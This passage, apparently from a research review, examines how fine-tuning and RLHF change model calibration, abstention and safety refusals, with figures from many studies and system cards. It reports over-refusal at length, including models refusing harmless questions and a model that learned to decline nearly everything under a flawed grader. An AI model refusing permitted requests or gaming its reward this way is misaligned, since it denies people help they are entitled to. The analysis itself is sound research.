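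They tried two corrections, neither of which needs questions with known answers. The first gives the reward model extra training, so that it prefers high confidence on the better response of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score for the answer without its confidence statement, a is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward for an answer that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 for one that scores one point below.

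These are the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered without reasoning first. The last column is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
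| RLHF, retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| RLHF, adjusted scores | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration, but in this table it reduces calibration error, as it does in four of the six tests that Llama 3 8B answered without reasoning. The error fell here because accuracy rose more than confidence did. If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. By that calculation, RLHF raised average confidence from about 93% to 94% and accuracy by nearly 5 points. Mistral 7B gained little accuracy, and its error rose slightly on most tests.

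Adjusting the scores lowered average confidence to about 82% on this test without reducing accuracy. On four professional subjects from MMLU, however, accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 50.5% after ordinary RLHF. The AUC on CommonsenseQA hardly changed, so the model's confidence was still almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The correction mainly made the model less confident about everything. Leng and colleagues did not measure how often the models declined to answer, so it is unclear whether a corrected reward model would also make a model more willing to admit ignorance.

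### Rewarding only correct answers

When a program checks the answer, as in RLVR, the model gets no extra reward for sounding confident and no reward for declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that this makes reasoning models less likely to abstain, but their main comparison could not isolate the effect. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the idea directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

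In one experiment, researchers trained four Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 problems from mathematics competitions. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but that reply earned 0 points, the same as a wrong answer, while a correct answer earned 1. After training, all four models abstained less often on three sets of unanswerable questions. For example, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's abstention rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

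This drop is much larger than the one or two points Tülu 3 lost in its RLVR stage. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Shi and colleagues counted only the phrase "I don't know" in the answer box as declining to answer. A model that wrote "cannot be determined" would count as having answered.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the point on those only for "I don't know". OpenAI's o3-mini made these versions by removing or blurring a necessary detail, or by adding a contradiction. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so nobody can work out which number was erased. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged 87% to be properly unanswerable.

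| Test | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, ordinary | With 10% unanswerable | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ordinary | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Accuracy, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Accuracy, competition mathematics (AMC) | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

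Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable reversed the loss of caution in three of the four models, but lowered accuracy by up to about 8 points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still abstained on only 4% of the word problems and needed a larger share of unanswerable examples. Larger shares lowered accuracy further, and when half of the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy in mathematics fell from 36% to 25%.

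The caution carried over from mathematics to factual questions such as where all aliens are located. However, Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on answerable questions only in mathematics. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would have scored 100% on their factual test, so Qwen's 99% could mean either that it recognizes unanswerable questions very well or that it has stopped answering factual questions.

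### A small model against much larger ones

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used the same altered mathematics problems but also measured unnecessary abstention. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with SFT on 4,600 examples based on parts of AbstentionBench, and then with reinforcement learning on problems of which about 30% were unanswerable.

For an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and correctly explaining what was missing earned another 0.7. For an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" lost 1. The model could also earn a point for using the required format. These are the results on a test of about 2,900 questions:

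| Model | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Correct on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1 trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 56.9% | 11.5% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct with five examples in the prompt | 66.2% | 15.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 8.5% | 78.6% |

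Abstain-R1 recognized more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, but it also declined more than twice as many questions that it should have answered. It was about 10 points less accurate than a version trained without unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues emphasize that it was more accurate than the model they started from, but the first comparison better measures how caution affects accuracy.

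The test also favours Abstain-R1 because most of the test questions come from the same parts of AbstentionBench as its SFT examples, and the larger models had no such training. With five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model came within 2 points of Abstain-R1. The same prompt raised abstention in the untrained 3-billion-parameter model from 9.4% to 59.2%. Much of the training's effect was therefore to make the model abstain by default, as it could already do with a few examples in the prompt.

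The training carried over to Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test that was not part of the training data, but the gains were much smaller than on the main test. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while unnecessary abstention rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. Accuracy stayed at about 53%.

The penalty for unnecessary abstention was essential. Without it, the model abstained on 82.4% of the unanswerable questions in the main test, but also on 36.2% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%.

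### Scoring a wrong answer below no answer

Developers can label the altered mathematics problems as unanswerable in advance, but they must test each model before labelling ordinary factual questions this way. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids labelling such questions by using a three-valued reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It compares this with a right-or-wrong reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else.

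Their training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question. It makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the model answers correctly twice, answers wrongly five times and declines once. The three-valued rewards average −3/8, so declining, at 0, is above average and becomes more likely. If it instead answers correctly five times and wrongly twice, the average is 3/8 and declining becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to decline questions it gets wrong more often than right.

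The right-or-wrong reward gives declining to answer the same score as a mistake, −1. If any response in the group is right, declining becomes less likely. If none is right, all the responses score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The prompt always allowed "I don't know". These are Llama's average results without any documents to consult:

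| Further training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on the true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT, "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Models trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave the most correct answers and never declined to answer. Compared with that reward, the three-valued reward lowered Llama's correct answers by 5.7 points and its wrong answers by 42.8. For Qwen, the drops were 10.0 and 57.7 points. Compared with no further training, the three-valued reward lowered correct answers by only 1.1 points for Llama and 4.1 for Qwen. SFT on the true answers made Llama less accurate, as would be expected from Gekhman and colleagues' results if many of the answers were new to it.

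The paper does not describe the preference data or the reward model behind its RLHF results, so those results are weak evidence about RLHF in general. A comparison with DPO is more informative because the preference pairs are known. For questions the model could not answer, the preferred response was "I don't know" and the rejected one was a wrong answer. With documents to consult, Llama answered 51.1% of questions wrongly after DPO, compared with 18.8% after training with the three-valued reward. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs reduced this to 31.7% in the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

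The caution carried over to question sets that were not part of training. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, wrong answers fell from 53.9% to 18.9%, while correct answers fell only from 34.0% to 33.2%. On school mathematics problems, the model trained with the three-valued reward declined to answer 2.7% and got slightly more of them right than before, while the model that had learned "I don't know" through SFT declined 91.3%. These tests include answerable questions from outside the training data, so they are better evidence of selective caution than the factual test in the hallucination-tax study.

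Raising the reward for declining to answer makes a model decline more often. On CRAG with retrieved web pages, Llama declined 15.4% of questions when the reward for declining was −0.5, 24.0% when it was 0 and 33.7% when it was 0.5. The first increase lowered the share of correct answers only slightly, from 57.7% to 56.6%, but the second lowered it to 50.5%.

The quality of the grader matters at least as much. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a simple rule-based check, the model being trained learned to decline nearly every question and gave no correct answers. The check probably rejected many right answers because of their wording, so that answering earned less reward on average than declining.

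Wei and colleagues also trained models of different sizes with the three-valued reward. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family on CRAG, with retrieved web pages:

| Parameters | Wrong before | Wrong after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.4% | 16.2% | 45.1% | 38.1% |
| 7 billion | 38.4% | 17.3% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| 32 billion | 27.1% | 18.2% | 56.2% | 58.2% |

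Before this training, the smallest model gave far more wrong answers than the largest. Afterwards, all three gave about the same number, and the models of different sizes differed almost entirely in how many questions they answered correctly. The smallest model's correct answers fell by 7 points as it reached that level of caution, while those of the larger two did not fall. The models could read web pages, so their correct answers reflect skill at using documents as well as stored knowledge.

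## Refusals on safety grounds and the cost to harmless questions

A model may also decline a question it could answer well, because its developer has decided that some answers could do harm. The main side effect of this caution is over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless questions, as when Claude 2.1 would not explain how to kill a Python process. There is fairly good evidence that RLHF alone can produce refusals, because they appeared in one early set of experiments that used almost no other post-training.

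### How preference data teach a model to refuse

In those experiments, Bai and colleagues collected two sets of human preferences. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a model for help with ordinary writing and question-answering tasks and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of two responses. The reward model learned to give that response the lower score.

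This arrangement favours refusal, because a bare refusal is almost never the more harmful of two responses, however little it helps. If both responses are harmful, the comparison shows which is worse but not what a good response would look like, and Bai and colleagues thought such data were probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, confirms that the workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

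Automatic graders can also create an incentive to refuse. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prints the instructions for a language model that judges harmlessness. The judge must consider whether a response is offensive, assists a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice "without modesty or care", and then answer yes or no. The instructions include no test of usefulness, so "I can't help with that" should always pass.

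Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other. A reward model trained mainly on harmlessness therefore tends to prefer the less helpful of two responses. Training on both sets of preferences largely solved this problem. Larger reward models judged both qualities better and depended less on the exact mixture of the two sets, so scale seems to help, at least in the reward model.

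A reward model can learn to favor refusing harmless prompts even when it is trained on a mixed dataset. People trying to provoke a model use alarming words far more often than people who want help with an email, so those words are a good predictor of whether refusing is right. Suppose refusing is right for 80% of the training prompts that contain "kill", and answering is right for the other 20%. A reward model that detects the word but cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart will predict a reward of 0.8 for refusing and 0.2 for answering. Under the formula for ideal RLHF, with β at 0.1, a model that starts by refusing 5% of these prompts will end up refusing more than 95%, including the harmless ones. With β at 0.5, it will refuse about 15%.

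Harmless questions can also be refused because their wording is unusual. Bai and colleagues showed that a detector for inputs unlike ordinary requests could reject most harmful requests after seeing few or no examples of them, but it also rejected harmless requests that were just unusual.

In its 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta tested the effect of safety training data by keeping the helpfulness data fixed and adding safety data in steps. As the safety data increased, the model refused harmless requests more often. These false refusals remained very rare on ordinary requests but were much more common on harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

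### Measuring both kinds of error

A test of over-refusal needs harmful prompts as well as harmless ones, because a model that answers everything never over-refuses. *XSTest* (2023) has 450 prompts, written so that safe and unsafe ones resemble each other. One such pair might ask how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Some of the safe prompts ask for private information about fictional characters. The researchers read every response themselves, because refusals take many forms, and sorted them into three types:

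- Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer.
- Full refusal includes responses that only suggest something else to ask or do.
- Partial refusal combines the two, as when a model warns that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then lists ways to pass the time there.

Llama 2's chat model refused many of the safe prompts. An early model from Mistral refused hardly any, but it also answered some of the unsafe ones. The researchers reported this to the company.

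Hand-written tests are small, and developers can train on them. *OR-Bench* (2024) instead generates prompts automatically. Its definition of over-refusal includes refusing obviously innocent questions, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history, and borderline ones, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. Among the models it tested, those that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

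Despite that correlation, which resembles the one Muhamed and colleagues found for flawed documents, a model can improve on both measures if it gets better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A stricter refusal threshold alone makes a model answer fewer harmful prompts but also refuse more harmless ones. Both benchmarks compare finished models that differ in both size and training, so they cannot isolate the effect of size.

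### Answering the safe part of a request

Much of the trade-off comes from treating refusal as a yes-or-no decision about the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from this in GPT-5. It starts with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 gave full details when the wording resembled an engineering exercise but refused when it sounded more like someone wanting to light something, so the refusal would not stop anyone who could rephrase the question.

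Their alternative, called safe completion, judges the response instead of the request. The model learns to answer fully, to give only general information, or to decline while offering an explanation and alternatives. SFT introduces these three kinds of response, using examples that a model wrote with the safety policy in front of it. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s

where h is a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and s is a score from 0 to 1 for safety. A severe violation of the policy has s = 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. Good alternatives and a clear explanation count towards h even if the model withholds what the user asked for.

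These invented scores show the effect on a request that could serve either a good or a bad purpose:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

If the request were harmless, a fully detailed answer would be completely safe and would receive a reward of 1.0, ten times the reward for a bare refusal. The reward therefore discourages over-refusal without a separate penalty.

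OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. Its earlier rules on wrongdoing required the model to refuse anything that sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions. The new test is whether a response would make harm materially easier. A model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example. Intent still matters to some extent, because if a user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse even questions the policy would otherwise allow.

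To test safe completion, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models that also differ in many other ways. A reasoning model graded four responses from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts, sampled from safety-related ChatGPT conversations. In the controlled comparison, safe completion made responses to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three types of request, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

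Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged responses to another 2,000 prompts:

| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completion | 90% | 56% |

The remaining unsafe responses were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

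The helpfulness results are less relevant to over-refusal than they seem. In the controlled pair, the automatic grader found only small gains on benign and ambiguous requests, but a gain of more than 1 point on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and safety education scores 2, so a model could gain a point on malicious requests just by explaining its refusals. Offering useful alternatives scores 3, but *XSTest* would count that response to a safe prompt as a full refusal. Someone with a legitimate fireworks display also gets less from GPT-5 than from o3. On the more neutrally worded request, GPT-5 withheld the numbers and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

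Other developers have made similar changes. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic aimed to build an assistant that is never evasive and explains its objections when it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research using SFT and RLHF to encourage explanations and safer alternatives, partly because training focused on refusal can be shallow and easy to break.

### Over-refusal in the models of autumn 2026

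Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports figures for both kinds of error on single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. A harmless response is one that does not assist with a harmful request. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts on sensitive subjects that the model declined. The claude.ai columns give results with the system prompt used in Anthropic's consumer product.

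| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |

The system prompt made every model safer but also more likely to refuse benign prompts. For Fable 5.1, it cut the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response from 5.3% to 0.5% and added about one refusal per 300 benign prompts. No training took place between the two measurements, so a developer can trade one error for the other with instructions alone.

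However, the trade-off differs between models. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on both measures. The Sonnet line is the least capable of the three, which fits the idea that stronger models are better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, though the models' training also differs.

Small differences in over-refusal can matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects are harmful, and every harmless response to those 100 counts as a refusal. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 would correctly refuse about 100 requests and wrongly refuse 34. Sonnet 5 would wrongly refuse about 152, so most of its refusals would be mistakes.

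Fable 5.1's lower safety score without a system prompt comes mostly from requests about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the request but then give related practical details to try to reduce harm. Anthropic's graders were deliberately strict and flagged many responses even though they discouraged drug use. Partial answers in general have this weakness, because someone has to decide which part is safe.

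Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports similar results. The model rarely refused benign requests, and its harmless response rate was slightly below that of Opus 5. As an agent, it helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious tasks least often. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in security-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones.

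In tests with prompts designed to get around safety training, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure covers only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of ambiguous requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so Astra can refuse a harmless question from one person and answer the same question from another.

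Comparing developers by their over-refusal rates would be a mistake, because Anthropic's benign prompts, *OR-Bench*'s generated prompts and OpenAI's sample of real conversations differ in how close they come to being harmful. A model that wrongly refuses almost no prompts in one set could wrongly refuse many in another. Anthropic also revises its tests, so even the figures for its own models change between system cards.

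### Refusals from outside the model

Anthropic's over-refusal figures also leave out the separate classifiers that monitor conversations in its products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when these classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of the flagged requests were harmless. The share of sessions affected may be far above 0.59%, although sessions and test prompts are not directly comparable.

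In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on a more detailed account of which uses are benign. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, this reduced blocked biology requests by about 85%, though areas such as virology and toxicology are still restricted. Anthropic did not need to retrain Fable 5 itself.

Classifiers can also distort tests of what a model knows. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions it gave Fable 5. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure, so neither set measures Fable 5's knowledge of those subjects.

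Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 make a cleaner comparison because their parameters are identical. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Does safety training make models admit ignorance?

Li suspected that safety tuning made Claude Sonnet 4 decline so many questions about founding dates and research fields. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests could also make it say "I don't know" more often, if it learns a general habit of declining. But unlike a refusal, which depends on what the request is about, an appropriate "I don't know" depends on what the model has stored.

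The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows Mythos 5.1 moving towards answering more than Mythos 5, in both abstention and refusal. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on factual questions that it had to answer from memory, and it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. Without a system prompt, its over-refusal rate fell from 0.03% to zero and its harmless response rate fell from 97.1% to 94.7%.

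Other comparisons suggest the same pattern, but they are weaker evidence. Sonnet 5 refused more than Sonnet 4.6 in the security tests, and Anthropic also reports that it hallucinated markedly less, though that may be because it knew more. GPT-6 Astra resists forbidden requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it abstained far more often on answerable questions about Arctic science than Terra, another GPT-5.6 model, did.

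A shared tendency to decline is only one possible explanation, because the developers may have changed several kinds of training at once. More frequent abstention does not require safety training, since Shi and colleagues made a Qwen model abstain far more often by changing only the mathematics problems in its training data.

The two models in OpenAI's controlled pair differ only in their safety training. Yuan and colleagues graded them for safety and helpfulness. Running Pan and colleagues' two-pass test on both would show directly whether the change in safety training also affected their willingness to admit ignorance.

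## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers often can't tell from a model's answers alone whether post-training has erased a fact or only made the model less likely to state it, so some examine the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Those numbers should still distinguish a true statement about the fact from a false one if the model has retained the fact, but not if post-training has erased it.

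Each layer of a transformer gives every token a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. Attention heads copy information between tokens, and feed-forward sublayers, which earlier research links to stored facts, update each token separately. Researchers can read a hidden state with a simple classifier called a probe, replace it with a state from another run (activation patching), or add a fixed list of numbers to it (steering). A probe can show that information is present, but researchers have to change the state to test whether that information affects the answer.

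### Stored facts before and after post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used all three methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It compared each base model with its developer's finished Instruct version and with a version post-trained only with SFT.

For patching, they paired true and false statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Four worked examples in the prompt showed the model that it should respond TRUE or FALSE. The procedure for each pair was:

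1. Run the true statement and save the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. Run the false statement and save its hidden states in the same way.
3. Run the false statement again, but replace one hidden state with the state from the same token and layer of the true statement.
4. Record the logarithm of P(TRUE)/P(FALSE), and repeat for every token and layer.

If a replacement moves the answer towards TRUE, the replaced state carries information that the model uses to classify the statement as true or false. Averaging over many pairs shows where that information is. In every model, it was mainly at the subject, the object (here, the country) and the last token of the prompt.

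Post-training hardly changed the maps. In the Llama family, the base model's map correlated at about 0.98 or higher with those of the SFT and Instruct versions on all seven sets of statements. Mistral's correlations were nearly as high, except on one set where the SFT version usually classified false statements as true, so patching had little to detect. One of the seven sets consisted of facts from the SFT training data, so the agreement extends to facts used in fine-tuning.

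These correlations probably overstate how similar the maps are. Before comparing them, Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which removes small differences. Even then, single positions differed by up to half of the scale. Some agreement is also inevitable, because replacing the last token's state in the final layer copies the true statement's answer. Two of the sets compare numbers, such as seventy-eight and seventy-three, which hardly tests stored facts. Still, if post-training had moved facts to other parts of the network, the change should have been visible in the sets about cities and Spanish words.

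Du and colleagues then patched hidden states between the base and post-trained models. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. The post-trained model can therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but it has also developed new ones that the base model can't use.

This is good evidence against wholesale erasure, but it comes from simple statements that the models could mostly judge correctly. A state patched in from the base model already contains the result of the base model's recall, so patching cannot show whether the post-trained model could have recalled the fact by itself. The study also did not separately examine facts that a model got right before post-training and wrong afterwards, which are the ones most likely to have been lost.

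### Truth, refusal and confidence

A model's hidden states also differ in a consistent way between true and false statements. Du and colleagues measured this difference as

t = average state for true statements − average state for false statements

and called it the truthfulness direction. It was very similar in the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama. They found it with five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On statements about cities, the base model's direction classified the Instruct model's states correctly 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own direction. On scientific facts, the figures were 80.9% and 82.5%.

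The direction also affects the model's answers. Subtracting the base model's direction from the Instruct model's states made the Instruct model label the statement that Paris is in France as false with nearly 100% probability. Across six sets of statements, the base model's direction changed the Instruct model's answers about as strongly as the Instruct model's own direction did.

The same calculation with harmful and harmless requests gives a refusal direction. The Llama base model already refused 21% of the harmful requests, but its refusal direction bore little resemblance to those of the post-trained versions. Du and colleagues tested whether each direction could make a model refuse harmless requests:

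| Model | Refuses normally | With its own direction added | With its base model's direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat version | 3% | 68% | 27% |

In the three finished models, the base model's refusal direction was much less effective than the model's own. Post-training therefore seems to change how a model represents refusal far more than how it represents truth. This fits the view that models learn facts mainly in pretraining and caution mainly in later training, at least for safety refusals.

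The SFT version of Llama is an exception, since the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have made the Instruct version less prone to refuse. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of DPO, because the SFT version is from Tülu 3 and the Instruct version is Meta's, so their SFT data also differed.

Du and colleagues also looked for the cause of the overconfidence that often follows post-training. They examined entropy neurons, which are units in the last feed-forward sublayer that hardly affect which token ranks first but make all the probabilities flatter or sharper, much as temperature does. Of the ten they identified in each model, eight to ten were the same before and after post-training, with nearly identical weights, so they concluded that these neurons do not explain the change in confidence. However, they did not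 compare how strongly the neurons respond to a given question, which could still differ if post-training changed the signals that reach them.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) points to another possible source of overconfidence, at least in the confidence that models state in words. It traces the problem in instruction-tuned models to a small set of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them improved calibration considerably. The paper suggests that post-training may strengthen this tendency, but leaves the comparison of pretrained, SFT and RLHF checkpoints to future work.

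### How a familiar name can lead to a false answer

To find out whether models have an internal signal of what they know, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder. This tool approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is called a feature and often corresponds to a recognizable idea. The number a in front of it measures how active the feature is, and b is a constant.

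Researchers asked Gemma 2 models for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the unknown-name features responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a nonexistent film called "20 Angry Men".

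The dictionary came from the base model, but its features also affected the chat model. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B made the chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent details about a nonexistent player. Google had included examples of declining in Gemma 2's fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning seems to have linked a signal from pretraining to a new response. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

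The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Certain attention heads collect details from a name and pass them to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to known names too. The feature may therefore make a model less able to retrieve a fact, as well as more likely to decline to answer.

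Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in its online series Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how such signals could control whether a model declines to answer. Given an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model completed it with "pickleball", but when a user asked the same question in a chat, it declined to answer because it had no record of such a person.

According to the study, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group. Michael Jordan's name activates enough of the suppressing features for the model to answer "basketball", but Batkin's does not. A default response also fits the fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues, in which the training data determined how a model responded to unfamiliar questions.

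This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested detail is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. The known-name features were active, though less than for Jordan, and helped suppress the "can't answer" features. The model declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. It also declined for Karpathy when the researchers suppressed the known-name features strongly enough.

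A model can recognize a name without having stored every fact about the person or institution it refers to. Mistaking recognition for knowledge could contribute to the wrong founding years that models often gave for well-known institutions in Li's survey. Recognizing the institution would make a model more likely to answer, even if it had never stored the year.

### Whether models normally rely on these signals

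The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku gave mixed results. Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made it output words such as "Underspecified", but activating the unknown-name features for Jordan did not make it decline to answer. The effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activity, so the Transformer Circuits Thread study concludes that it has found only part of the mechanism.

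Ferrando and colleagues used large changes too, about twice the size of the hidden state itself. A push that strong can produce behaviour that the feature does not cause in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested the same features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B at values that occur naturally. They copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one, and calculated

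strength = change in abstention after copying / normal difference in abstention

Suppose a model declines 70% of questions about unknown names and 10% of questions about known ones, a difference of 60 percentage points. If copying the feature's value makes the model decline 13% of questions about known names instead of 10%, the strength is 3/60, or 5%. A strength of 100% would mean that the feature alone could produce the whole difference.

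Che and Li confirmed that the features distinguish known from unknown names and that strong steering changes abstention. But at natural values, each feature transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The method did detect the effect of a refusal direction, so it was not too weak to detect any effect.

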